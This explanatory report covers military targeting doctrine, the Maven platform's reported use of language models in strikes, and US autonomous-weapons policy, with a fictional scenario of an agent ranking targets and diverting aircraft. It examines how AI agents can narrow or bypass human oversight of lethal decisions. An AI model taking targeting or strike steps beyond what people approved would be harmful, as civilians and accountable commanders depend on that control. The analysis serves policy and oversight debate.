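# Where planning support ends and autonomous weapons control begins in military targeting

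## How do militaries choose and strike targets?

Military targeting is how armed forces decide what to attack, with which means and in what order. Intelligence analysts study the enemy and propose targets, planners match weapons to them, lawyers advise on the law of war, and a commander approves the result. Armed forces have begun to hand parts of this work to artificial intelligence, including language models, the software behind chatbots. These systems can sort reports, rank possible targets and draft plans, with a person giving final approval.

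A person may approve every strike while software selects which strikes that person considers. Suppose a program ranks 400 possible targets and shows an officer the top ten, and the officer studies and approves all ten. No weapon fires without a human decision, but no human has looked at the other 390 targets or knows why the program ranked the tenth above the eleventh.

In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, Burgos-Herrera says AI tools inform a trained targeting officer, but the choice of target is "fundamentally a decision that a human should make". Blanchard and Bruun (2025) of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute warn in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that people who rely too heavily on such tools can become passive approvers of whatever the tools recommend. Both can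 be right, because an officer may formally make the decision but exercise little judgment in practice.

### Decision support, weapons and the software between them

A decision-support system is software that gives people assessments or recommendations and does not itself apply force. Blanchard and Bruun divide its output into descriptions, such as flagging a vehicle in drone footage; forecasts, such as predicting where an enemy column will go next; and recommendations, such as proposing an attack on that column. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, defines these systems by the presence of at least one human decision between their output and any use of force.

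An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage (use force against) targets without further action by an operator. States and lawyers dispute how much "select" covers. Such a weapon need not contain any modern AI. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects ships from incoming missiles, has been in service since 1980, and during an engagement it searches, tracks and fires without operator input. US policy has a separate category, the semi-autonomous weapon system, for weapons meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected.

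Command software links sensors, units and weapons and can assign tasks among them. This software, which some authors call the orchestration layer, is harder to classify. Sari counts Lattice, made by the American company Anduril, as decision support because it combines sensor data into a shared picture of the battlefield and produces no physical effect. But Anduril, in a description Sari also quotes, says Lattice connects "thousands of sensors and effectors", and "effectors" is a military term for weapons and other means of acting on a target. Whether such software only supports decisions therefore depends on what its users allow it to send over those connections.

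A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools and take several steps toward a goal without a prompt for each one. In a headquarters, an agent might search an intelligence database, rank what it finds, draft an order and pass the draft to the command software. If the order then waits for an officer, the agent has supported a decision, but it is harder to call this decision support if the software forwards the order to a weapon without waiting.

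A person is "in the loop" when the system cannot proceed until that person acts, and "on the loop" when the system proceeds by itself while the person watches and can step in. These phrases are less informative than they sound, because each describes one step and targeting has many. A headquarters could keep one officer in the loop to approve strikes and another on the loop while software reorders the day's target list, but have nobody overseeing the software when it discards candidate targets.

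### The deliberate cycle

Armed forces set out their procedures for commanders and staffs in official publications called doctrine. The most detailed public account of targeting is NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), still the alliance's current edition. The American counterpart is Joint Publication 3-60. Its newest edition dates from September 2024, according to the reference list in the U.S. Air Force's *Support to Unit Level Targeting* (2026). The Defense Department has limited the joint publication to people with an access card, though it has released an older edition, *JP 3-60* (2018). The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) announced a new edition of the service's own targeting doctrine on May 1, 2026, with 50 revised definitions and new requirements for limiting harm to civilians.

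NATO and the United States define targeting in almost the same words, as selecting and prioritizing targets and matching a suitable response to them. Ranking targets is therefore part of targeting, whether a person or a machine does it. They define "target" differently. NATO's definition covers any area, structure, object, person or group that a force can act on, by lethal or non-lethal means. The United States entered a formal reservation and keeps a narrower definition, under which a target is an entity or object that performs a function for the enemy. NATO also warns that calling something a target does not make an attack on it lawful, and that a legal assessment must come before every engagement, which matters for any automated target list.

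Deliberate targeting means planned strikes on targets that have passed through the full cycle, which NATO divides into six phases. The Air Force also has six phases, in the same order but with slightly different names. It calls the second "Target Development and Prioritization", while NATO puts the main ranking in the fourth. In practice, staffs rank enemy systems when they decide what to study, then targets when they nominate them, and then the whole list when it goes to the commander.

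**Commander's guidance.** The first decision is a political one, made by the North Atlantic Council, where the member governments sit. The Council approves target sets, which are broad categories such as air defense forces, missiles or electric power. The commander of the joint task force, who runs the operation, then sets objectives and limits within those sets. If the staff wants to attack something outside them, the request goes back up for approval. The targeting annex to the operation plan records this phase. It specifies who may approve which attacks, how certain an identification must be, how staffs must estimate civilian harm and what they must archive. Much of what looks like a decision made in combat applies rules already set in this annex.

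Member states and component commands (the air, land and naval forces under the joint commander) submit possible targets to a **candidate target list**. No one has yet confirmed that these are valid targets. Many analysts contribute to the list, and no one person decides what goes on it. Software that scans large amounts of intelligence is most useful at this stage.

**Target development.** Analysts next build a file on each candidate. NATO's basic standard has five elements: what the candidate is, where it is, what it does, why it matters and what it looks like. Further rounds of work add enough detail for a legal review and later for an attack. Intelligence staff lead this work and decide when a file is ready. Every target must have an electronic target folder, which NATO keeps as an operational record so that a later investigator can see what the staff believed. There is much less of a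 record for candidates that never received a folder.

**Legal validation.** Intelligence staff first check that the target's file is accurate. A Target Validation Board then decides whether the target fits the commander's objectives, the rules of engagement and international law, and whether the sources are credible. The joint commander or a delegate chairs the board, supported by operations, intelligence and legal staff. Lawyers advise the commanders, who remain responsible. Validated targets go on the joint target list, or on the restricted target list if the commander wants to limit how or when forces may attack them. A separate no-strike list covers places and objects protected by law or policy. NATO calls it imperative to keep formal records of the decisions and the advice behind them, especially during this phase and when the commander gives approval.

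The allies apply slightly different tests here. When staff doubt whether a normally civilian object is helping the enemy's military action, NATO presumes that it is not. The United States rejects this presumption in another of its reservations, holding that customary international law contains none. The same target folder could therefore be rejected in one headquarters and approved in another, and a program that scores candidates for legality would have to follow one view or the other.

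**Matching weapons to targets.** In the third phase, planners decide which weapon or other action would produce the desired effect, and analysts estimate the likely harm to civilians. They vary the weapon, the method and the time of attack, since a building may be full at noon and empty at night, so timing is considered well before anyone schedules a strike. NATO says these estimates are "to aid and not replace the judgement of the commander". The staff's written products are the estimate, a list of nominations and a draft of the prioritized list. If a flying unit later adjusts the weapon solution that higher headquarters gave it, the U.S. Air Force requires its targeting staff to make sure the change reaches the authority that approves engagements, for validation before the mission.

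**The prioritized list.** Staff rank the nominated targets according to the commander's intent and guidance. A coordination board of the headquarters and its component commands reviews the ranking. The joint commander gives final approval but can delegate approval of the draft to the board. Unlike earlier lists, the resulting joint prioritized target list "represents a formal order to component commands to engage targets". It covers a fixed period, such as that of one air tasking order, which assigns missions to aircraft. Each component command then receives its own extract.

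Other people can still stop a strike at this point. Some sensitive targets need review at NATO's strategic level or in a national capital, and any member state can refuse to let its forces take part in a particular attack. The United States describes a slightly different sequence, in which a team in the air operations center normally drafts the target list, the joint commander approves it, and the center turns it into an attack plan.

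**Positive identification and strike.** Component commands write the orders, and pilots, gun crews or other units carry them out. Before attacking, these units need positive identification, which NATO explains as reasonable certainty that an object with a defined function and location is a valid military objective. This judgment must reflect current conditions, because the target folder may describe a command post that the enemy left yesterday. The units must cancel or suspend the attack if the objective turns out not to be military or if the expected civilian harm would be excessive, even if a commander has already approved it. Orders, mission reports and footage from the weapon system document what happened.

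During assessment, analysts estimate the damage to the target, its function and the larger system it belonged to. They recommend attacking again or removing the target from the list, and the commander decides. Their reports inform the next round of guidance. NATO also wants the reports archived so that it can answer later allegations that its commanders or forces acted improperly.

Sari, who analyses the same doctrine from a lawyer's perspective, concludes that militaries select targets through a series of political, operational, legal and other filters rather than in a single act of choice. Each filter removes some of the candidates that passed the one before. A machine could in principle apply any of them, but some suit machines better than others. Discovering targets depends on correlating large volumes of data, whereas judging whether a source is credible is hard to reduce to a formula.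 If Sari is right, the commander who signs in the fourth phase decides only on the targets that remain, not on those removed earlier. Human staffs have always filtered targets for their commanders, but a commander can ask a human analyst why they set a target aside.

### When there is no time for the full cycle

Dynamic targeting covers strikes on targets that a force found or chose too late for the full cycle. NATO includes validated targets that did not make the day's plan, targets still in development, and unexpected targets. Dynamic targeting differs from deliberate targeting in timing, which has little to do with whether the target can move. The 2021 edition of the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* calls it a mistake to equate deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones. It also allows staffs to use the dynamic process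 to adjust planned targets when plans change, so American doctrine already uses the faster process to revise approved plans. The 2026 edition reinforces that dynamic targeting is a process, not a type of mission.

The common American version of the process has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. NATO adds a seventh, "exploit", between engage and assess, for using any opportunity the strike creates.

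1. **Find.** A sensor or a report picks something up, and staff judge whether it deserves more attention or a departure from the existing plan.
2. **Fix.** Specialists identify the object, establish its exact position and work out how much time the force has to attack it.
3. **Track.** Sensors stay on the object to preserve the identification and to show the movements of civilians nearby.
4. **Target.** Staff check the rules of engagement, the limits on civilian harm and the risk to friendly forces, and settle on a weapon. Final approval belongs to this step, together with the order to the unit that will strike.
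5. **Engage.** The unit attacks while others keep watching the target and its surroundings.
6. **Assess.** Analysts establish whether the attack worked and whether to repeat it.

When an unexpected target appears, staff in one room have perhaps a few minutes for steps that took days of board meetings. They must still develop, validate and prioritize the target. The commander's guidance, the approved target sets and the rules of engagement remain in force, because they existed before the target appeared. Sari notes from the 2018 American joint doctrine that staff may know such a target in less detail when the strike goes ahead.

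The right to approve a strike is called target engagement authority. A commander who holds it may delegate it if the operation plan permits, and NATO recommends delegating it to the lowest practical level after weighing the type of target, the risk and the expected civilian harm. When aircraft support troops in contact with the enemy, the ground commander can let a forward air controller clear the release of weapons for a specific engagement, but the commander remains responsible for the ordnance. An official from the nation that lends the aircraft may also have to agree. Self-defense falls outside both kinds of targeting, as does combat so immediate that neither procedure is feasible.

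For the most urgent cases commanders make part of the decision in advance. A time-sensitive target is one that calls for an immediate response, because it endangers the force or will soon disappear. NATO prints a sample table for such targets, and its rows show how much a commander can settle before anything has happened:

| Sample target | Who approves the strike | Standing instruction |
|---|---|---|
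| High-threat air defense missile system | Component command | If it threatens or will soon threaten planned air missions, attack with any available asset |
| Loaded mobile launcher for ballistic missiles | Joint task force commander | If it is in range of NATO forces or key infrastructure, attack immediately with any available asset |
| Political leader who poses a threat | NATO's supreme commander in Europe | Limit the person's ability to control forces, or capture the person |

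The sample table gives air defense systems and launchers precedence over all planned targets. A staff applying it to a launcher does not need to rank the target, because the commander ranked the whole category weeks before. The staff must still establish that the vehicle is a launcher, that it carries a missile and that it is in range. It must also get the joint commander's approval and find a weapon. NATO treats diverting aircraft from other tasks as a separate risk, and a coordination cell in the joint operations center settles disputes between the component commands over such diversions. Afterward, the record consists of the table, the target nomination, the order to the striking unit and the component command's report.

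Outsiders can follow this procedure only so far, because the detailed American version is in a manual with restricted distribution, *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), from ALSSA, the center that writes shared procedures for the services. Militaries also face pressure to delegate more targeting decisions. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from the British defense institute RUSI, urges European forces to prepare commanders for decentralized decisions in high-intensity war. Where parts of targeting are automated, it also recommends clear frameworks for accountability and for meaningful human control, the standard that many states and campaigners want in international rules. These two aims partly conflict, because a junior officer with a few minutes and a screen has fewer ways to question a proposed target than a board with a day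 to review it.

### A fictional headquarters

In the second week of a war, a hypothetical joint task force has forty candidate targets, each with a folder. The commander has approved ten for the day, in order of priority, but the force has weapons for only six strikes. A language-model agent can access the intelligence database and the command software but cannot fire weapons. It produced the first ranking of the forty targets, proposed which weapon should go to which target, and now keeps the schedule up to date.

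Even on a quiet day, at least four of the ten approved targets will survive, and the order of the list determines which. There are 210 ways to pick six targets out of ten, and all of them contain only targets the commander has approved. If the agent moves the eighth target up to third place because of a new report, another target loses its weapon, even though the list still contains the same ten targets.

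At hour six, before the first strike, a drone films what looks like a mobile missile launcher on a road at the edge of a village. Nobody knew about the vehicle that morning, so it is not on any target list, it has no folder, and no board has validated it. The commander's standing guidance follows the NATO sample, so a loaded launcher in range takes priority over every planned target, and only the joint commander may approve the strike. Nobody yet knows whether this one is loaded. Sending an aircraft after it would leave five weapons for the ten approved targets. The vehicle may drive off within minutes, or fire. It may also reach open country, where an attack would put fewer civilians at risk.

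The agent ranks the launcher first, chooses to divert the aircraft assigned to the sixth target, and calculates that the best time to strike is in eleven minutes. The command software presents this as a request on the commander's screen, with buttons to approve or refuse it. Months earlier, the screen's designers decided whether it would also show the planned target that the diverted aircraft would no longer strike, the other aircraft that could be sent, and the later time when the launcher will be on a stretch of road with no houses nearby.

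## What do language models do in military targeting today?

That headquarters is fictional, but most of its equipment exists. The main American example is the Maven Smart System (Maven), a targeting platform from the data company Palantir that now includes language models.

Public evidence about Maven varies in quality. The Defense Department has publicly demonstrated some functions, and named officials have described others. Most press reports about language models in combat rely on anonymous sources. Palantir's videos and documents describe what the company offers, which may differ from what units use. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, is the fullest account and draws on all of these sources, including unpublished Palantir documents.

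### Inside Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 so that software could search drone video for objects of interest. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after employee protests, and Palantir replaced it. Staff see and use the project's results on a platform called the Maven Smart System. The project still includes other work, such as training image-recognition models.

In 2024 the version at Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. These platforms combine drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written documents on one map. Before these platforms, analysts sometimes worked from printouts made at terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, said his people once spent 97 percent of their time gathering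 data and 3 percent analyzing it.

Computer-vision models find and label objects in satellite and drone feeds, and each possible target appears in a yellow box on the operator's screen. Analysts are responsible for checking the labels. None of this needs a language model. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) points out that the parts of Maven that combine data and assess strike damage predate language models.

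Palantir connects language models to Maven through its Artificial Intelligence Platform, which lets staff question the data in ordinary English. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that the models also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action. He said they can find patterns over time in thousands of detections from the image-recognition software. A month of detections might show, for instance, that a truck visits the same warehouse every Tuesday. Palantir's documents also describe a searchable library of the rules on sharing intelligence with allies.

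In the Defense Department's demonstrations, a user selects a detected target and compares the available weapons or aircraft by distance, fuel and time to strike. An algorithm can propose and rank the options. The user picks one, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through surveillance feeds. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. CSIS does not identify the ranking algorithm as a language model or say whether a crew or another program receives the order.

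Planned strikes still go through the longer deliberate cycle. Maven can speed up several stages of that cycle, according to Defense One, but the resulting orders go to military units.

### A permanent program

On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record by the end of September. A program of record is an acquisition program with its own line in the defense budget. He also moved responsibility for the platform from the geospatial agency to Stanley's office. According to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), Feinberg's memo ties Maven to the Pentagon's plan to link sensors, weapons and commanders across all the services.

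Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that Maven was already in use in every combatant command, the regional and functional headquarters that run American operations. James Mazol, a senior research official at the Pentagon, later said that the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026).

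A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that the change could turn Maven from a system for sharing intelligence into one for command and control. Staff might then be "doing targeting off of it", in the official's words, instead of using it to find targets for people to review. The demonstrations suggest that Maven is already partly a command and control system, since a user can order a strike from it, but it cannot yet run a whole operation. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes Maven as built for intelligence and targeting, and contrasts it with software that plans missions, keeps aircraft out of each other's way and directs thousands of drones at once.

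### Venezuela and Iran

Anthropic, the American company that makes the language model Claude, was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified military networks. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would offer Claude on those networks, and Claude then supplied Maven's language functions.

There is little evidence about how the US military used language models in Venezuela. After American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, press reports indicated that Pentagon leaders had planned the mission with Anthropic's tools, including Claude. CSIS says they did so through an "unspecified Palantir system", which may or may not have been Maven. Neither the press reports nor CSIS gives Claude's exact tasks or a number of targets.

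Much more has come out about the war with Iran, which the United States and Israel began on February 28. The most influential report, in the *Washington Post*, cited anonymous sources. The version in the Pakistani newspaper The News, *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), reports that American forces used Maven to help strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to a summary in The Decoder, a German technology site. Citing the *Guardian*, the same summary adds that Maven recommended weapons, taking account of stocks and each weapon's past performance against similar targets, and used automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike.

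These reports attribute the functions to Maven, which contains many models, but some later accounts credit Claude itself. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says Claude reportedly helped orchestrate the 1,000 attacks. Defense One, relying on Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, disagrees. It says Claude helped coordinate Maven's other modules, as a sophisticated interface for the operator, and did not directly recommend targets. TechRepublic's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* repeats a still more modest list that Pentagon officials gave CBS News: summarizing long reports, organizing logistics data and finding gaps in supply chains.

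The accounts conflict less than they appear to. When an officer asks for the ten most urgent missile launchers, the language model might pass the request to a scoring program and write up the answer. An engineer would call the model an interface, but the officer would receive a ranked list of targets from a chatbot and might not know which program ranked them. If the model also selected the facts in the write-up, it would influence the officer's view of the targets without ranking anything.

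#### How many targets, and how much time?

Harper reported that Stanley gave the largest figure on the record at a conference in September, when he said Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That averages about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. The 1,000 targets struck on the first day average one every 86 seconds.

Neither figure measures how long anyone spent on a decision. Staff can build target files long before a war, and an attacker that chooses when to start may have many targets already approved. The first day's rate was about three times the later average, which is consistent with a prepared list but could also reflect an early surge of aircraft and missiles. The totals also don't distinguish strikes in which a language model played some part from those in which it played none.

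Estimates of the time saved are less precise:

- Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said AI can help his planners do hours or days of work in seconds, according to Defense One.
- One of the *Post*'s anonymous sources, in a passage that the Ukrainian site Hvylya quotes, said Maven and Claude had turned "weeks-long battle planning into real-time operations".
- An anonymous official at the geospatial agency told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition.

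In the best-documented comparison, about 20 soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven during exercises in 2023 and 2024 to match an Iraq War targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff. Palantir had not yet announced its arrangement with Anthropic for most or all of that period, so Claude probably contributed little or nothing to the result. Much of the speed now credited to chatbots may come from putting all the data on one screen.

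It is also uncertain whether the software makes strikes safer for civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia. Civilian harm rose after the US began using the AI, and the investigation found no evidence that the AI had reduced it. The timing alone does not prove that the software caused the increase.

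#### Who decided?

American officials say that people selected the targets. Defense Department policy required humans to select all targets, according to Defense One. A department official told NOTUS that policy meant "ensuring a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". The official did not say which decisions are critical, so it is unclear whether they include ranking targets.

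The worst known error of the campaign was a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, which killed 175 people. According to the Pentagon's preliminary investigation, the building had once belonged to a neighboring military base but was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. Defense One concludes that Maven let the process run faster than people could check it. That is plausible, but the faulty record was years old and could have misled a slower staff too. The findings Defense One reports do not attribute the choice of the school to Claude.

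### The models that replaced Claude

In late February 2026, after a contract dispute over limits on the use of Claude, the Pentagon moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Claude stayed in Maven for some time afterward. Palantir had built prompts and workflows with Anthropic's coding tool and would have to rebuild parts of the software, according to *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026), a Reuters report in The Star. In mid-March, Stanley said it would take more than a month just to start replacing Claude, as Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported. If his 38 days began with the first strikes, Claude was probably available in Maven throughout them.

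In September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told reporters that the work on Maven had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said Maven's users had newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT, which they liked "a lot better" than Anthropic's model, and xAI's Grok, which they found faster than both. Michael was a party to the dispute, so his account of which models are in use deserves more weight than his account of which ones soldiers prefer. In October *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (Prensa Libre, 2026), a Spanish version of a BBC report, said the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

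ChatGPT and Grok also joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil on August 31 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). That portal is a separate, unclassified service for general work, and a model's presence there is not evidence that anyone uses it for targeting.

Evidence about Claude may apply poorly to its successors. As Scientific American noted in an article on the replacement, each model fails in its own way, and operators who have spent months learning one model's weak points must start again with the next.

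### From answering questions to carrying out tasks

Unlike a chatbot, which waits after each reply, an agent keeps working toward its goal. Maven has a feature for building agents, Maven Agent Studio. Palantir's documents, as quoted by CSIS, describe "interactive assistants equipped with enterprise-specific information and tools".

An officer who wants to know what has changed at an enemy airfield can ask a chatbot for yesterday's detections, then today's, then the differences, deciding after each answer what to ask next. An agent could run all three searches, identify four new fuel trucks, look up which drones are nearby and draft a request for a closer look. The officer would give one instruction and read one result, while the software would make several small choices in between, including that the fuel trucks were worth a closer look.

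In one of the examples Palantir published in March 2026, drone detections went into Maven and then to an agent, which recommended possible next steps. A Palantir video from 2023 went further. According to VICE, it showed a fictional operator using a chatbot to send out a scouting drone, compare possible attacks and arrange jamming of the enemy's communications. The video showed what Palantir hoped to sell, and it does not establish that any unit works this way.

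An agent with access to Maven's strike-ordering function could order strikes unless its designers required a person's approval first. CSIS describes no agent in Maven that orders a strike by itself. It also describes a companion feature, Maven Logic, that lets people without programming skills build, test and release functions that run on language models. A targeting cell with such a tool might change how it ranks targets from one day's list to the next.

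Progress on agents is uneven outside Maven. A Navy photograph from July shows the GenAI.mil task force training sailors to build AI agents, but in September an official with access to the portal complained to Vincent, "I can't build agents."

### Ukraine's Delta

Volunteers began Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, in 2016 as a digital map to show soldiers in the Donbas what was in front of them. Ukrainian forces added functions as they needed them during the war, including live drone video with AI analysis, identification of friendly units, secure messaging and the separation of drones in crowded airspace. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Delta takes in data from drones, commercial satellites, acoustic sensors, allied intelligence and civilians, who send reports through chatbots such as eVorog. Delta later gained links to NATO's data standards and to a Polish artillery system.

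Delta's strength is coordination, while Maven is stronger on intelligence and choosing targets. Ukraine fields about 400 types of drones, and US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told senators that Delta joins "every single drone, every sensor, and every shooting platform" in one network. CSIS lists no language model among Delta's functions, and in the typical strike it describes, three to six people handle a single drone and a commander decides whether to attack. A network like Delta could still matter a great deal for autonomy, because an AI agent connected to it could reach many more weapons than one connected to an intelligence database.

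The agent in the fictional headquarters ranked targets, diverted an aircraft and proposed the minute of the strike. Reports from Iran also describe target ranking, but they disagree about Claude's part in it. In public demonstrations, Maven compares aircraft by time to strike, which is close to the other two tasks. None of the accounts above shows a language model changing an approved plan or choosing the moment of an attack. The table includes vendor demonstrations of functions that no official has confirmed are in use.

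| Use | Step of the targeting cycle | Output | Language model? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling objects in images and video | Finding candidates | Information | No | Public demonstrations (CSIS) |
| Summarizing reports | Target development | Information | Yes, Claude | Pentagon officials (TechRepublic) |
| Finding patterns in many detections | Target development | Information | Yes | Former official (CSIS) |
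| Suggesting and ranking targets | Candidate and prioritized lists | Recommendation | Disputed | Anonymous sources (The Decoder); disputed by Defense One |
| Evaluating legal grounds | Legal validation | Recommendation | Unclear | Press report (The Decoder) |
| Recommending weapons | Matching weapons to targets | Recommendation | Unclear | Press report (The Decoder) |
| Ranking aircraft or weapons for a strike | Matching weapons to targets | Recommendation | Not identified as one | Public demonstrations (CSIS) |
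| Sending a user's strike order | Order to the striking unit | Instruction from a person; unclear whether a crew or a machine receives it | Not identified as one | Public demonstrations (CSIS) |
| Proposing next steps from drone detections | Finding candidates and planning | Recommendation | Yes, an agent | Vendor's examples (CSIS) |
| Ordering drone reconnaissance by chatbot | Finding candidates | Instruction to a machine, at a user's request | Yes | Vendor's 2023 video (VICE) |
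| Assessing strike damage | Assessment | Information | Not needed | Press analysis (Defense One) |
| Sharing Delta's map and analyzed video | Finding and tracking | Information | None listed | Think-tank study (CSIS) |

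## What counts as an autonomous weapon under United States policy?

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the main American rule on autonomy in weapons, covers two of the three tasks that the agent performed in the fictional headquarters. A weapon can rank targets and choose when to fire without counting as autonomous, as long as a person selected the targets. The directive does not mention the third task, changing an approved plan. It excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so analysts generally read it as leaving out headquarters software such as Maven.

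Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the first version of the policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), in November 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on January 25, 2023. The two are easy to confuse because an official web address still holds the 2012 text. Even the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes definitions that refer to a "human operator", although the 2023 text has only "operator". President Trump ordered another update in June 2026, but no new version was public in early December, so the 2023 text is the latest known version.

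### Autonomous, supervised and semi-autonomous weapons

The directive calls a weapon system autonomous if, "once activated", it can select and engage targets by itself. This includes operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems, such as the Phalanx gun, which let operators stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable but can choose and attack targets if the operators do nothing. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that finds and destroys enemy radars, was arguably autonomous under the same definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026).

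A semi-autonomous weapon system is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. As long as an operator keeps control over the decision to select, the weapon can itself perform functions the department lists, including finding, tracking and identifying possible targets, pointing them out to operators, "prioritizing selected targets", "timing of when to fire" and homing in on the target. Ukraine used small drones of roughly this kind against airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025. Operators picked the target groups on their screens, and each drone could then adjust its route after losing its radio signal and prioritize targets with its own computer vision, according to Just Security.

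"Prioritizing selected targets" refers to targets that somebody has already chosen. Ranking candidates that nobody has chosen yet is closer to pointing out possible targets, which the list also allows. In both cases, an operator must make the selection, which the department defines as identifying a target or a specific group of targets "for engagement". On a narrow reading, selection means the last choice before an attack, so the earlier filters that Sari describes do not count as selection.

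An operator is "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". A language-model agent therefore cannot be an operator, no matter how much of an operator's work it does. If only the agent has chosen a target, no operator has selected it.

A specific target group is a discrete group of potential targets, such as a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft. A general class of targets, or a type such as one model of tank, does not qualify. An officer can select "the six tanks at the bridge" and leave the order of attack to a semi-autonomous weapon, but cannot select "enemy tanks". The department has not explained how tightly bounded a group must be or, for instance, whether a scattered formation is still the same group.

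The two main definitions classify a weapon as autonomous based on what it can do, but as semi-autonomous based on what the department intends it to do. Taken literally, both cover a drone that can choose its own targets but that the department intends to use only against targets chosen by operators. Anduril's Altius drones, for example, can carry out a whole mission by themselves. The company has marketed them as supervised by an operator, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must approve each attack. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on whether its user decides to allow it.

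The classification of homing missiles that find their target after launch also depends on procedure as much as engineering. Such a missile attacks what its seeker detects, and it may be unable to tell the intended ship from another ship nearby. The department still counts it as semi-autonomous if crews follow tactics that "maximize the probability" that the seeker will detect only the targets they selected. Under this rule, people can select a target by controlling what the missile will encounter, without marking the target itself.

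### The senior review

The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires senior officials to approve some of them twice. Its rules amount to a series of questions.

1. Is it a weapon system that the directive covers? The directive leaves out anything that is not a weapon system. It also leaves out cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers manually, mines and unexploded ordnance.
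2. Is it semi-autonomous, with no mode in which the department intends it to work as an autonomous weapon? If so, it needs no senior review.
3. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that defends a staffed base or a crewed ship, aircraft or vehicle against urgent or massed attacks? It is exempt if it selects only equipment as targets, such as incoming missiles, and not people.
4. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that defends remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels on operations? The same exemption applies, again only for attacks on equipment.
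5. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment? This exemption covers some kinds of electronic attack.
6. Has an earlier senior review already approved it? That approval remains valid unless changes to the algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take the weapon outside what officials approved.
7. If none of these exemptions applies, three officials must approve the weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
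8. Before the weapon enters operational use, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

At the first approval, the officials check the design and the test plans. The weapon must be designed to complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else to stop or prompt an operator for more input. The design must also account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. By the second approval, testers must have shown that the weapon works in realistic conditions, that trained operators can understand its controls, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

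Exempt weapons skip only the senior review and still go through ordinary acquisition approval, testing and legal review. The department's acquisition rules must require a written record of why each weapon is exempt. A program office that is unsure can ask the Autonomous Weapon System Working Group, a panel of policy, legal, testing and military staff. The 2023 revision created this panel and added a flowchart of the review but imposed no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense.

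#### Waivers and section 1061

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials involved in the two approvals can ask the deputy defense secretary to waive the senior review. The 2012 text did not allow a waiver of the legal review. The 2023 text drops that exception, but its waiver clause covers only the senior review, and a separate paragraph still requires the services to conduct legal reviews of their weapons. A waiver could therefore let a weapon into service without the three officials confirming that its legal review was complete, but the review would still be required.

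Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* now requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees in writing within 30 days of any waiver under Directive 3000.09 or any directive that replaces it. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology, and estimate how long the waiver will last. It must be unclassified but can have a classified annex.

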